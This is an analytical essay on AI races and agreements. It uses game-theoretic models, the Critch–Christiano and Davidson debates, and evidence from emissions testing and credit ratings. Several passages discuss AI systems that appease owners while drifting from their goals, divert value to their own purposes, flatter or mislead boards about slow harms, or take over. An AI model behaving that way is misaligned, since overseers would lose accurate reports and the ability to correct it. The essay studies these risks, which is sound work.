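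The threat also depends on the cheater ending up with only 1 per round. Suppose instead four rounds of cheating give it a lead the rival never closes, so that it earns *L* per round even after the rival starts racing. Restraint then requires δ⁴ ≥ 2/(5 − *L*). If *L* is 2, δ must be at least 0.90. If *L* is 3 or more, no δ below 1 is enough, because the cheater does at least as well after discovery as it did under the agreement. A navy that has sunk the enemy's fleet may be in this position, but a shop that was first to automate its pricing probably isn't, since its competitors can license similar software.

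### Detection and the shrinking response time

A firm can hide how much it delegates more easily than a country can hide a missile silo, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing is likely to promote secrecy. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model how secrecy affects an agreement between two AI developers. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, and each firm can develop AI at any speed up to 1, which is faster than *g*. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that ends all their profits. The firms agree to keep pace with safety research, but each sees the other's progress only after a lag.

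A firm that secretly races during a lag of length *T* gains a lead of *T*(1 − *g*). If safety research moves at half of full speed, hiding progress for six months gives the cheater a lead worth three months of full-speed work, which it keeps even if its rival then races. When the risk of disaster is moderate, the agreement can survive only if the lag is short enough. When the risk is high enough, the agreement can survive any lag, because cheating would endanger the cheater's own profits too much. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag by placing outside evaluators inside the companies.

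The time available to respond to cheating can also shrink while everyone complies. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and one six months behind. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, because most of its progress had come from the leader's ideas and fewer of these remain to be learned as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so after two years a secret programme by the follower would need less than six months to catch up. The leader therefore needs more monitoring to deter one.

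After about 19 months in Gan's example, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to about 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the first day. The inputs are illustrative, so these figures aren't forecasts. They also leave out the security risk of letting a rival's inspectors into one's data centres. Still, they suggest a five-year pause would need much cheaper monitoring than Gan assumes, or some limit on the growth of computing power.

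### The stag hunt

Some rivals may have no wish to cheat in the first place. In a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Here are payoffs with that structure:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Firm races | 3 | 2 |

A firm that is sure its rival will hold back now prefers to hold back too, since restraint then yields 4 and racing yields 3. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is better when *p* is above two thirds. A firm that is 60 per cent confident will race, because it expects 2.6 from racing and 2.4 from restraint, even though it would prefer that neither firm raced.

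Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma need a penalty that makes cheating unprofitable, but in a stag hunt they need only good reasons to trust each other, such as inspections or a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. The stag hunt also fits what earlier sections called anticipation, in which two firms delegate because each believes the other is about to. In that case, reassurance might achieve most of what a penalty would, and more easily.

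*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma. If the winner would probably lose control of what it built, a state gains nothing by racing against a rival that has stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms and find that the result depends on how the risk of disaster compares with the profit from going further. When the risk is relatively low, each firm continues whatever its rival does, but when it is high, each wants to stop if and only if the other stops.

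Fudenberg and Koh begin that paper with an exchange at Davos in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if all his competitors joined, and he replied "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Their answers fit both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma, since in both games the players do better if they all hold back than if they all race. To tell which game they are in, someone would have to ask each man whether he would keep going if he knew the others had already stopped.

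In *Racing to Ruin*, the outcome depends heavily on trust, because each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. If it is intermediate, they could either stop immediately or race endlessly, and better monitoring can at first make things worse. A firm that expects to learn quickly when its rival stops may prefer to let the rival stop first, and neither stops if both wait.

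The hopeful results for superintelligence assume a disaster that destroys the competitors themselves, which proxy drift mostly doesn't do. The lender whose software turned away good applicants kept its profit while other people were harmed. Its payoffs therefore look more like a prisoner's dilemma, and those results don't apply to it. An agreement among such lenders would need monitoring and penalties, though cheating would rarely give a lender a permanent lead.

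### "Racing to the precipice"

Two-player games also leave out the number of rivals and differences in their skill. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race that includes both. Each of *n* teams has a skill level *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

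A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. When *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, so the cut gains it ε*se*/μ. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/*n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives:

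*s* = μ/(*en*), or full safety if this is more than 1

The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the results of all three formulas for a race with μ = 2, where skill can vary twice as much as safety.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if nobody knows any skill levels | If each team knows its own | If everyone knows all |
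|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity raises the risk of disaster because it makes losing worse. Extra teams raise it because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to be the one whose shortcuts cause the disaster. Information raises it because close rivals learn that they are close. With enmity at 1, a leader who knows its lead is 0.2 cuts its safety to 0.2 to stay ahead, and the chance of disaster is then 80 per cent.

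Adding teams or information can sometimes make the race safer. When teams know only their own skill and skill matters a lot, five teams can be slightly safer than two, because only unskilled teams take risks and a larger field is less likely to have an unskilled winner. When skill matters little and enmity is low, the race can be safer if teams know everything about each other than if they know only about themselves.

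Information about rivals is dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model but helps sustain an agreement in the repeated game. In their model, teams choose their level of safety once and can't respond to each other, so learning a rival's strength only gives them a reason to cut corners. In the repeated game, players who see how a rival behaves can reward restraint and punish cheating. Inspectors for an AI agreement would therefore ideally report whether each party is complying and reveal as little as possible about how advanced it is, although in practice these may be hard to separate.

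Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds that extra competitors make each company race harder. With three companies, a dangerous period of AI development that takes 18 months in a race would take 69 months under a common rule. Gan assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe in the race, and the rule reduces it to about 4 per cent. A company that adopts the slower pace alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only part of the way.

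### Evolutionary race models

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams work out their best choice exactly. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), simulated teams instead copy whichever strategies do well, so selection happens through imitation. Teams race in pairs over a number of rounds, earning a little each round and a large prize at the end. A careless team moves *s* times as fast as a careful one, but with probability *p* it suffers a setback and loses everything. Some teams are always careful, some never are, and others start carefully and then repeat their rival's last move.

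In a short race the final prize matters most. Two careful teams share it, and so do two careless ones, who arrive *s* times sooner but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − *p*. Teams therefore do better if all are careful than if all are careless when 1 > *s*(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1 − 1/*s*. Care spreads by imitation only if *p* exceeds a higher threshold, 1 − 1/(3*s*), because a careless team takes the whole prize from a careful one.

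If careless teams are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. When the risk is above 78 per cent, care spreads without any agreement. When it is below 33 per cent, the teams do better if they all take the risk. Competition leads to a coordination failure only in the wide range between, where the teams end up careless although they would all prefer to be careful.

Teams that copy their rival's last move make no difference in short races, because the careless team wins before retaliation can hurt it much. In long races, where the income from each round outweighs the prize, careful teams and copying teams generally take over if carelessness is risky enough or likely enough to be found out. This matches what happens in the repeated game when a lead becomes permanent. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) objects that most such models assume a winner-takes-all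 race, and AI development need not be one. Ordinary commercial delegation has no obvious finishing line, so the long race is probably the better guide to it.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, ran a similar race with people. Their main analysis covers 338 participants playing in pairs. The unsafe option moved a player 1.5 steps per round instead of 1. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reuses the game, the unsafe option also earned a player 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe opponent and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, and the risk grew with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

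The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, and that their attitudes to risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction was correct. In unplanned analyses, people chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. These results need repeating, but they fit the idea that fear of a rival can matter more than the size of the danger. They are weaker evidence about broken agreements. Two unsafe players earned twice as much per round as two safe ones, so at the lowest risk both could do better by racing.

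### How long an agreement lasts

Real agreements also end because of elections, wars and false alarms. If an agreement has a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, the chance that it lasts 30 years is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, the chance is about 74 per cent. The agreement may not need to last 30 years if it only has to hold until engineers can give AI systems goals that are harder to measure. Even with a 5 per cent chance of collapse each year, it has about a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years.

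The 21 per cent figure counts any collapse as final, but governments and firms can often revive an agreement. If an agreement that collapses with a probability of 5 per cent a year has a 20 per cent chance of revival in each year after it lapses, it will be in force about 80 per cent of the time in the long run:

share of time in force = revival rate/(revival rate + collapse rate) = 0.20/0.25

With a revival rate of 2 per cent, the share is only 29 per cent.

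Whether 80 per cent is enough depends on what happens during the gaps between agreements. Suppose each year without an agreement carries a 10 per cent chance of lock-in, after which nobody will accept the losses from reversing delegation. If agreements are never revived, the chance of getting through 30 years without lock-in is about 39 per cent. With a 20 per cent revival rate, it is about 67 per cent. These rates are invented, but they show that a high collapse rate is weak evidence for the third premise unless revivals are slow or lapses quickly do permanent damage.

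### Olson and Ostrom on groups that govern themselves

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups usually fail to act in their common interest, even when every member would gain. Suppose a firm spends $2 million on caution, which brings its industry $10 million in public trust, shared equally. If the industry has four firms, the cautious firm receives $2.5 million, so it gains $500,000 even if no other firm joins it. With fifty firms, it receives only $200,000 and loses $1.8 million.

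On Olson's theory, a few AI developers might agree on limits that the millions of firms using their systems could not. He thought large groups could still succeed through coercion or through benefits reserved for members who contribute. An insurer that covered only firms with human checks would offer such a benefit.

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics, studied communities that share fisheries, pastures and irrigation water. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes groups that had managed such resources for generations without a central authority or private ownership. At Alanya in Turkey, fishers drew lots for their starting places and moved along one place each day, so everyone got a turn at the best spots. If someone fished in the wrong place, the fisher whose turn it was would confront them.

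Ostrom found that the lasting arrangements had several features in common. It was clear who could use the resource, the users helped to make the rules, and people accountable to the users watched for cheating. Users had cheap ways to settle disputes, and penalties started small and grew with repeated offences. Small first penalties matter because people make mistakes. If firms race forever after the first apparent breach, and each year has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, their agreement has at most about a 21 per cent chance of lasting 30 years.

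She also described communities that failed, so her work doesn't show that users generally succeed. Delegation to AI lacks some features that helped the fishers at Alanya. A bank can't easily see whether a rival's loan officers really decide or just approve what the software suggests, and the applicants who suffer have no part in making the rules.

### Competition between regulators

When firms can't police themselves, a government can impose a common rule, but governments compete too. In the earlier lender example, delegation saved the lender $3 million and did $10 million of harm to others, so a government that counted everyone's interests would forbid it. Suppose the lender could then move to a neighbouring state and serve the same customers online. The ban would cost the home state $4 million in taxes and wages, and the customers would still suffer the same harm. The neighbour faces the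 same choice, so both states may allow such delegation, although they would be better off if both banned it.

This problem is much smaller if the rule depends on where the customers live. If a state requires a licence to lend to its residents, a lender has no reason to move unless it is willing to lose those customers. Competition therefore weakens regulators most when a rule depends on where a firm is based or when much of the harm falls abroad. It may also weaken them when voters judge a government by a proxy such as the investment it attracts.

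Licensing doesn't help a government worried about a foreign army or AI developer. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan finds that a monthly ceiling on risk in the leading country lowers the chance that it causes a catastrophe but raises the chance of one worldwide, because a follower that keeps racing can catch up when AI is most dangerous. A government that accepts this reasoning will hesitate to restrain its own companies until it has an agreement with its rival. Like an agreement between firms, this agreement would depend on detection, trust and recoverable leads.

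## Whether capable AI would help rivals reach an agreement

An AI system could inspect a rival's data centres around the clock, or give a president a frank assessment of where a race was heading. This would help rivals detect cheating and build trust, so they might become able to keep to a joint limit on delegation around the time they needed one. AI researchers debated this in 2021 and 2025, and much of the disagreement was about what makes an AI system trustworthy.

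### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch imagined a "production web" in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Competing technology companies sell an AI assistant that can do most of a manager's job. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts it. The most automated companies, in fields such as construction, materials and utilities, negotiate faster than firms with human managers and come to trade mainly with each other. Within a few years, most of them have replaced all their workers.

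Each company in the web aims, loosely speaking, to maximise production. Goods become very cheap, which makes it hard to prove harm in court, because competition law focuses on consumer welfare. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time everyone is sure, people depend on the web for their basic needs and can't shut it down. It eventually uses up resources that people need but machines don't, including farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

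Critch then retells the story with different details. In one version, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and start to boom, so stricter countries relax their rules. Every version ends the same way. Critch calls the underlying process a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whichever people or organisations carry out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. Someone who wanders off will hurry to catch up, and the group gets there whoever walks in front. Changing the whole group's mind may even be easier than persuading one person to stay away.

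Competitive pressure thus gives the robust reading of "unable to coordinate" a mechanism. But the three versions aren't independent evidence that the pressure is strong, because they all assume that slower firms lose. One reader of the post objected that big firms can stay inefficient for a long time, which fits the wide productivity gaps within industries.

### Christiano's question

In the comments on Critch's post, Paul Christiano asked which decision by an AI running a company would harm the company's owners. He argued that an AI that really did what the owners wanted would automate everything, join the web and produce as efficiently as any rival, but would give the owners the proceeds. If food or oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as other systems worked to secure electricity. If it saw that all the companies were heading for disaster, it would explain this to the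 board.

Critch answered that by then the board would have stopped holding such meetings. At first, the AI chief executive regularly checks its plans with the board. The board decides that these check-ins slow the company down and tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead because rival boards have done the same. Critch saw this as a failure of bargaining, since every board wishes the others would stop but they fail to reach an agreement, and competition law may stand in their way.

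Christiano replied that an AI that keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they want is a textbook case of misalignment, which engineers could in principle fix without any agreement between companies. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree. He pointed out that 0.9999 is close to 1, but 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. This is a fair warning that small errors can accumulate, though it matters much less if the system lets its owners correct them.

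Critch and Christiano came close to agreeing in the end. Critch wrote that "failing to cooperate on alignment" was the problem, and Christiano thought their views were broadly the same. They still disagreed about how much a company would lose by continuing to serve people.

### The price of keeping human values

Christiano thought this loss would be very small, and cited an argument about colonising space by Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk. Shulman imagined two civilisations spreading out from neighbouring stars. One wants to create happy lives, and the other only wants to expand. The first can expand just as ruthlessly until it has claimed the most distant galaxies within reach, and then start creating happy lives. Its only handicap while expanding is the extra computer memory needed to store its plans. If this slows its probes by a trillionth, they fall behind by a hundredth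 of a light year over ten billion light years. The expansion of the universe also puts very distant galaxies out of reach, which limits how far the probes can travel and keeps the delay too small to affect the outcome.

Values cost little in a race if their owner can put off acting on them. The economist Robin Hanson accepted this but remarked that it takes a lot of foresight and self-control. People on Earth also have to eat while the race is on, so Christiano gave an example in which one owner spends more than others. The average owner reinvests 99 per cent of their income and this one reinvests 95 per cent. He estimated that the owner's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction reinvested, the loss is even smaller:

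share kept = 10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

The owner loses about 31 per cent of the original share over an amount of growth that would take roughly 300 years at 3 per cent a year. But the loss depends heavily on how much the owner reinvests. An owner who reinvested only 50 per cent would keep about 1 per cent of the share.

Critch agreed that supporting people would take few resources in the long run, but he expected careless competitors to have a much larger advantage early on. He described two countries that want to preserve human values. In one of them, a faction that cares only about efficiency builds automated companies, which strengthen the country in steps too small to alarm anyone. The other country lets a similar faction grow so that it can keep up.

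Christiano asked why such a faction would outcompete people who cared about human welfare but invested just as much. Critch answered that the easiest way to invest would be to copy the faction's companies or buy into them, and that these companies would cooperate with each other better than the two countries did. Christiano doubted this, since an American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with a Chinese one would lose money. Critch replied that automated companies could still make deals that benefited both sides. They could, but that doesn't explain why they would bargain better than governments that had the same software.

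By Shulman's reasoning, a careful owner can copy everything a careless rival does, including dropping the check-ins, provided the owner can trust the AI to hand back control later. An owner who can't trust it has to keep checking, and human checks take up a larger share of the time as AI speeds up the rest of the work. So the argument works well for trustworthy AI, but much less well for the systems in Christiano's "whimper", which pursue proxies.

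### Davidson's objections

*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), the conference version of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that even incremental progress in AI could permanently end human influence over the economy, culture and the state. All three serve people partly because they need people to keep them running. A government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes, for example, has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. If AI does the work, that reason weakens, and citizens can no longer strike to press for a limit on delegation to AI.

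Tom Davidson, who also studies AI risk, doubts that this would disempower everyone if developers had solved alignment, and his argument is a smaller-scale version of Shulman's. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he points out that only dozens of people control the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. They would deal with each other repeatedly, which makes a stable agreement possible. They could also ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and would learn that they were about to lose power. If they still failed to agree, they could sit out the competition in a bunker and later take control of whatever their AI delegates had won.

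Davidson also asks how strongly competition would reward harming people, for instance by halting food production, compared with the forces against it. The question is reasonable, given how slowly selection has eliminated firms and states. One defender of *Gradual Disempowerment* answered a similar challenge by imagining two teams. One tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible within a week, while the other adds that its people must stay in charge. The defender expected the first team to win and its people to lose control. But the example assumes that only the stronger team survives the week, and a critic asked why both couldn't survive.

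Davidson guesses that total disempowerment despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than either a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power. But he thinks most people could lose their influence to a small elite. An agreement among a few dozen leaders would protect those leaders but might do nothing for applicants whom a lender's software wrongly rejects.

Davidson suggests that giving each person an AI to represent their political interests could correct many failures of oversight. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment* warns that a corporation's AI systems can easily share information and strategy, while the representatives of individuals must reconcile many different goals. The public could therefore lose ground to organisations even if everyone had a loyal AI representative.

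In the comments on Davidson's post, Kulveit objected that leaders often serve their institutions and have less control than they appear to. He compared them to the British king, who has little say over the taxes officials still collect in his name. Another reader pointed out that English kings mostly lost their power through violence or the threat of it. Charles I, for example, fought Parliament and was beheaded. This is a good objection to the idea that leaders can lose power unnoticed, but a president whose generals and donors all gain from a race may still be unable to keep a promise to stop it.

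One of Kulveit's co-authors added that rivals who want to cooperate must also agree on how to divide the gains. Suppose mutual restraint would be worth $10 billion in total to two companies. If the leading company insists on $7 billion and the other insists on half, they reach no deal, even though both would gain from one. A truthful adviser could tell them how much they would lose by failing to agree, but no calculation can determine which split is fair.

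### Davidson's version of the opposing case

Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. He imagines about 20 leading AI developers spread across the United States, China, Europe and the Middle East, with hundreds of other firms adapting their models. The AI systems don't seek power, but they are misaligned and use part of what they produce for purposes worthless to people. Firms and states that use these systems still gain an advantage over their rivals.

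People then justify what they are doing. They may say that AI has a right to pursue its own goals, or that events 20 years away don't matter. Most choose AI that plays down the danger, and developers stop offering systems that give embarrassing answers about it. A minority still uses truthful AI, but everyone else takes its warnings as an attack. Hundreds of officials, executives and owners would have to act together to stop the process, and since none of them expects to die, they have little selfish reason to try. In the end, AI systems divert more than 99 per cent of the value they create to their own purposes.

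AI inspectors can't solve the problem in this story. To confirm that a rival's AI will keep a promise, an inspector would have to examine that AI's code and all its training data. The rival refuses because the inspector might send its secrets to the other country, and the rival can't rule that out without examining the inspector in the same way. The two countries might avoid this difficulty by building an inspector together, but they would first have to cooperate on building it.

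Davidson finds this scenario coherent but unlikely. He expects fewer people to hold power, which would make agreement easier, and doubts that culture would change so much. He also thinks partial misalignment may not last, because millions of AI systems could work on fixing it. They would either make quick progress or prove so misaligned that an AI takeover became the main danger. But he concedes that alignment may get harder as AI becomes more intelligent, and that competition may leave few resources for alignment work.

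### Advisers that learn from approval

Critch's and Davidson's hopeful scenarios both depend on AI advisers that tell the truth. Developers often train AI systems on people's ratings of their answers, which makes approval a proxy for good advice. A user can rate an answer within minutes, but it may take ten years to find out whether a forecast about losing control was right. A system trained this way could become accurate about things users can check and misleading about slow harms.

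An illustration shows how much this could matter. Suppose a plan to delegate has a 30 per cent chance of causing serious harm in the long run. A truthful adviser gives a warning in 90 per cent of harmful cases and 10 per cent of harmless ones. If it gives none, the chance of harm falls to about 5 per cent:

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.05

An adviser that avoids unwelcome news might warn in only 20 per cent of harmful cases and 5 per cent of harmless ones. If it gives no warning, the chance of harm is still about 27 per cent. A board that believed the adviser was truthful would think the plan was nearly safe.

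Flattery could also make rivals trust each other less. Davidson suggests that states may want AI that flatters their motives and justifies their competitive behaviour. Such AI might tell each government that it was responsible and that its rival was the threat. In the earlier stag hunt, each side held back only if it was more than two-thirds confident that the other would too, so slightly biased advice could be enough to start a race.

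Davidson replies that AI has to be truthful where people can check it, and that this honesty may carry over to other questions. He adds that developers' own employees will want the truth, and that their companies could use truthful models internally even if they sold flattering ones. That would help a great deal if only a few dozen people had to agree. But he also recognises that a company may persuade itself that the product it sells is truthful. He gives no evidence on whether honesty carries over to questions nobody can check, which is an empirical matter.

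Leaders may also ignore honest advice. One of Kulveit's co-authors asked why politicians so often choose bad advisers today, and cited what the researcher Steven Byrnes calls "conservation of wisdom". On this view, an AI that only satisfies people's preferences won't supply wisdom they don't want. Davidson replied that advisers seem less likely to overlook a risk of extinction than a future much worse than it could have been. If so, they would be least helpful against most proxy drift, which falls well short of extinction.

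Approval-seeking advisers are also a problem for Critch's argument. In his answer to Christiano, the AI honestly tells the board what it will lose by dropping the check-ins. If every board hears this, they all know what they are losing by racing, which should make a bargain easier. If the AI instead tells them what they want to hear, a bargain is harder to reach, but the AI is misaligned in Christiano's sense, and better training might fix that.

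Kulveit uses a looser standard. He calls an AI aligned if it does what its developer wants and approves of, and resolves conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad. A flattering adviser could pass this test and fail Christiano's, which explains part of the disagreement about whether solving alignment would be enough. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Kulveit that it would not be. A commenter disagreed, citing corrigibility, which means that an AI lets people correct it. Corrigibility would let a board take back decisions, but the board would still need a reason to do so while its rivals kept delegating.

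Researchers could test part of this by training one AI adviser on users' ratings and another on whether its forecasts came true. If both gave equally good warnings about harms that took years to appear, Davidson's hope that honesty carries over would look much more plausible.

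## Cases in which competition lowered standards

Rivals were lowering standards long before anyone could ask an AI system for advice. In a race to the bottom, each rival lowers its standards step by step because it fears losing to those who lower theirs first. Falling standards do not by themselves show that such a race occurred, since a recession or a new political fashion can lower everyone's standards at once. The best evidence comes from places where the number of rivals changed while most other things stayed the same.

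### Vehicle emissions tests

New York State licenses private stations to test cars for pollution and fixes the price of the test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so a station can't attract drivers by charging less. It can still attract them by passing their cars, because most drivers care more about the certificate than about the clean engine for which it is a proxy.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. The average pass rate was 93 per cent. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after adjusting for mileage, model, age and neighbourhood. At that rate, roughly one in every hundred cars that would have failed passed instead.

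The effect is tiny, but it is hard to attribute to anything except competition. Stations that test only their own fleets, such as a police department's, have no customers to lose, and they were no more lenient when other stations were nearby. New stations, which badly need customers, responded to nearby competitors about four times as strongly as established ones.

The effect also depended on how easy it was to cheat. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the codes stored in the car's computer, but this also resets several indicators, which then stay unset for many miles of driving. The rules allow two unset indicators on cars from before 2001 and only one on newer cars. An extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones.

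The effect was far larger in Chile, where the government decides by public tender how many firms test cars in each local market. About half of the markets have only one firm. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) used more than 15 million inspections of older cars to study how existing firms responded when a competitor arrived. The share of cars they passed on the whole inspection rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Their pass rate on the emissions test alone rose from 90 to about 95 per cent, so the share of cars failing that test fell by about half.

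Most of the damage came when a monopoly ended, and further rivals added little to it. This probably explains the small effect in New York, where many drivers already had several stations to choose from. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which also has several competitors, they found practically no effect.

Chilean pass rates began to rise at least six months before the new competitor opened. Existing firms knew about a year ahead that it was coming, and they lowered their standards before it could take any customers, apparently to build a reputation for easy passes.

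The firms probably gained nothing from this as a group. The number of cars that need a test is fixed, so two firms share the same drivers whether both are strict or both are lenient, and a lenient firm risks losing its concession. Barahona and colleagues conclude that both firms would do better if both stayed honest, so the result is a coordination failure between them as well as a harm to everyone who breathes the air.

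Competition removed only part of the benefit of emissions testing. Barahona and colleagues calculate that vehicle emissions in Santiago are 31.3 per cent higher than they would be with one testing firm per market, and that without tests they would be 55.5 per cent higher than that baseline. Competition has therefore eliminated a little over half of the reduction that testing could achieve there. Outside Santiago, where more markets are monopolies, the figures are 18.6 and 49.1 per cent, so the loss is under two fifths.

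The harm from this leniency is less certain than the leniency itself. Barahona and colleagues also find that air pollution rose by about 20 per cent where a competitor entered, but they find no effect on road accidents. The pollution figure seems high, since wood stoves produce much of the fine-particle pollution in southern Chile. A Californian study they cite found that repairs after failed tests made no measurable difference to air quality.

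Tougher rules may not restore the standard. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its emissions limits, over half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. New York audited its stations nearly 7,000 times in 2010 and revoked 66 licences, and Chile also enforces its rules intensively. Barahona and colleagues would instead give each market to a single firm, chosen by tender, as Ireland, Portugal and Spain do. They call this the only solution in their April draft, but in another version, *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities* (2026), they claim only that it works.

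### Credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Regulators use ratings to limit the risks that banks, insurers and pension funds may take, so a rating is a proxy with legal force. The borrower usually pays for the rating and wants it to be high.

For decades, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated credit rating. Then a third agency, Fitch, grew through mergers and new business. Its share of bond ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) compared how Moody's and S&P responded in industries where Fitch grew quickly and in those where it grew slowly.

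Ratings from S&P and Moody's rose with Fitch's market share. A typical increase in that share was associated with a rise in ratings equivalent to upgrading one firm in five by one step. When Becker and Milbourn compared each firm only with itself, the figure was one in nine. The ratings also became worse at predicting default. Where Fitch's share was low, firms that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated as safe investments, compared with only 2.2 times where Fitch's share was high.

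Becker and Milbourn think that competition weakened the rating agencies' concern for their reputations. A strict agency gives up some business now to be trusted later, but that trust is worth less if rivals will take much of the later business. Investors are also slow to discover a bad rating, because many bonds mature ten or twenty years after an agency first rates them.

Becker and Milbourn tested whether Fitch had simply grown in industries where defaults were hard to predict, and found that company accounts predicted defaults just as well where Fitch was strong. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. This seriously challenges the claim that competition inflated ratings, although it doesn't explain why ratings became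 worse at predicting defaults.

The effect of competition may also depend on the rival. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of government debt from 2000 to 2016, found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained it.

S&P's corporate ratings became stricter in 27 developed markets between 1994 and 2016, according to *Market Power and Credit Rating Standards* (Hung, Kraft and colleagues, 2019). A company with the same finances received a rating 2.6 steps lower at the end of the period in the United States, and 4.3 steps lower elsewhere. But competition seems to have loosened standards in Japan. After American regulators recognised a Japanese agency in 2007, the global agencies lost market share there and became more generous to Japanese firms relative to firms in neighbouring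 countries.

These findings do not apply directly to the mortgage securities whose high ratings proved wrong in the 2008 financial crisis. Becker and Milbourn excluded those securities, and Fitch had been an important rater of them from early on, so there was no similar change in competition to study.

Lenient ratings have since appeared in a less public part of the market. American life insurers now hold $478 billion of bonds with private ratings, which the agency shows only to the investor who pays for them. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026) estimates from later defaults that these ratings are about one step too high overall, and three steps too high for bonds rated as safe investments. Competition among agencies may have contributed, but the use of private ratings grew most among insurers that stood to lose from a proposed change in capital rules. Regulators have been able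 to contest individual ratings since January 2026.

### Corporate income tax

Governments compete for companies partly by taxing them less. The Tax Foundation, an American research group, estimates that the average statutory corporate tax rate worldwide fell from about 40 per cent in 1980 to between 23 and 24 per cent in the early 2020s.

In *Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?* (2008), Michael Devereux, Ben Lockwood and Michela Redoano studied 21 rich countries between 1982 and 1999. When the average corporate tax rate in the other countries fell by one percentage point, a country tended to cut its own rate by about 0.7 points. This response was present only among countries that let capital move freely. If governments had been following the same economic ideas instead of responding to each other, countries with capital controls would probably have shown the same pattern, so this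 is fairly good evidence of competition.

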